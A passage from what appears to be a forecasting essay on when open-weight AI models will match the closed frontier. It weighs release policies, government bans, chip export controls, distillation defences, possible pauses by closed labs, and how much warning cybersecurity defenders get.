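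Moonshot's decisions matter most for the forecast, because it made three of the four models that led the open-weight field in 2026. It responded to the same worries by removing data instead of withholding weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, and this cut the chance of a contender from 80% to 50% in each period from February on, the chance that someone reaches 368 by the end of May would fall from 50% to 34%. Today's closed models are also candidates, because their developers could publish the weights later, as Meta did with Muse Spark half a year after its closed release.

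### Government restrictions

Discussion of banning open weights increased during 2026. In late July, Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026), even though Anthropic publishes no leading weights and competes with companies that do. In November, Meyers was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

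A U.S. ban on open-weight releases would stop Amazon and Meta from publishing and might stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but it would not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. All four of the year's leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies, so a Chinese restriction would delay the forecast release much more than an American one. Either restriction would have to take effect before the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish, and argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint.

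### Chips and distillation

The US Commerce Department has already tightened its rules, in autumn 2026, on Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Z.ai's GLM models were among the strongest contenders in the first half of the year, so this report is the most direct evidence for lowering the percentages in the early periods.

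DeepSeek is trying to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which are much less powerful. At 4-bit precision, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will offer 2 petaflops ($2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second), while Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers 50 petaflops for running models. A company can use more of the weaker chips, if it can get them and connect them well.

A chip shortage takes time to affect models' scores. A model that comes out in February has probably finished most of its pretraining by now, so the new rules should affect releases in summer 2027 more than the next one or two.

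Distillation could become less effective sooner, because developers can use a closed model's answers until the last weeks of post-training. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and closed companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is the most valuable part for training a student model. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this already. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of K3.1 Pro's quality came from closed models, so we can only guess at the size of the effect. If Epoch AI is right that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, losing it entirely would be a serious setback. That seems unlikely, though, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers read its answers.

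### A closed frontier that slows down

The closed companies may also slow their own development. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January to improve its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit on AI systems that help develop their successors. 刘 (2026) reports all three in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* but doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

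A pause would not change the target of 368, because Fable 5.2 has already set it. It could delay when an open-weight model reaches that target, since open developers would have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to learn from. But they would still gain on the closed frontier, even if their own progress slowed a little.

If closed models stopped improving, the backward lag would be a poor measure of how far open-weight models had caught up. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI released nothing better than Fable 5.2, and an open-weight model matched its score of 368 on 31 May 2027. The difference in scores would be zero, but the backward lag would be 203 days, the time since a closed model first reached that score. A forecaster who expects a pause should therefore predict scores and dates instead of the lag.

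### How much time defenders have

For people who protect hospitals, banks or software, the forward lag is the time they have to prepare between a closed model showing a new capability and anyone being able to run a model with that capability on their own machines. The median forecast date is too late for them to plan around, because they would have an even chance of not being ready in time. With the figures above, the median date for Fable 5.2's level is the end of May 2027. An organisation that will be ready by the end of March still has about a one in five chance of being late.

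A general score is only a rough guide to the danger an open-weight model poses. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access to do approved work in those fields. Users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model with Fable's general score. But the model would probably be weaker at cyberattacks than that score suggests, because open-weight models take longer to catch up in cybersecurity, and Moonshot and Alibaba now remove attack-related training data. Anyone preparing for cyberattacks should therefore forecast cyber capability separately, using cyber tests and past lags in that field.

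The warning period is most useful to organisations with access to Mythos. They can search their own systems for flaws with a stronger model than most attackers will have for some months. Other organisations learn that the capability exists, but have to prepare without access to the model.

In some cases the warning period is already over. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can protect users by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, whereas waiting for better closed models would not help.

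The same result also supports the case for open release. If an attack costs $1,000 to build, a browser maker can afford to check all its fixes in advance. DeepSeek argues that open weights strengthen society's defences in general, as well as helping research and transparency. A small software project can run an open-weight model without applying to Anthropic, and a bank can let it read confidential code that it would never send to another company. Security researchers can also study the same model that attackers are using, and it won't change or disappear during their work.

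This argument is more convincing the faster defenders can act. It is quite convincing for a browser that updates itself within days, but much less so for hospital equipment updated once a year, because an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. It is weaker still in biology, because finding a weakness in human defences doesn't produce a vaccine.

Developers could give defenders more time by waiting longer between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 12 days, which was long enough for a few outside tests but hardly long enough to fix anything they found. Waiting two or three months would let defenders use the model before attackers could remove its safeguards. It would also lengthen the forward lag by the same amount, and a company that waited while its rivals published at once would probably lose users to them.
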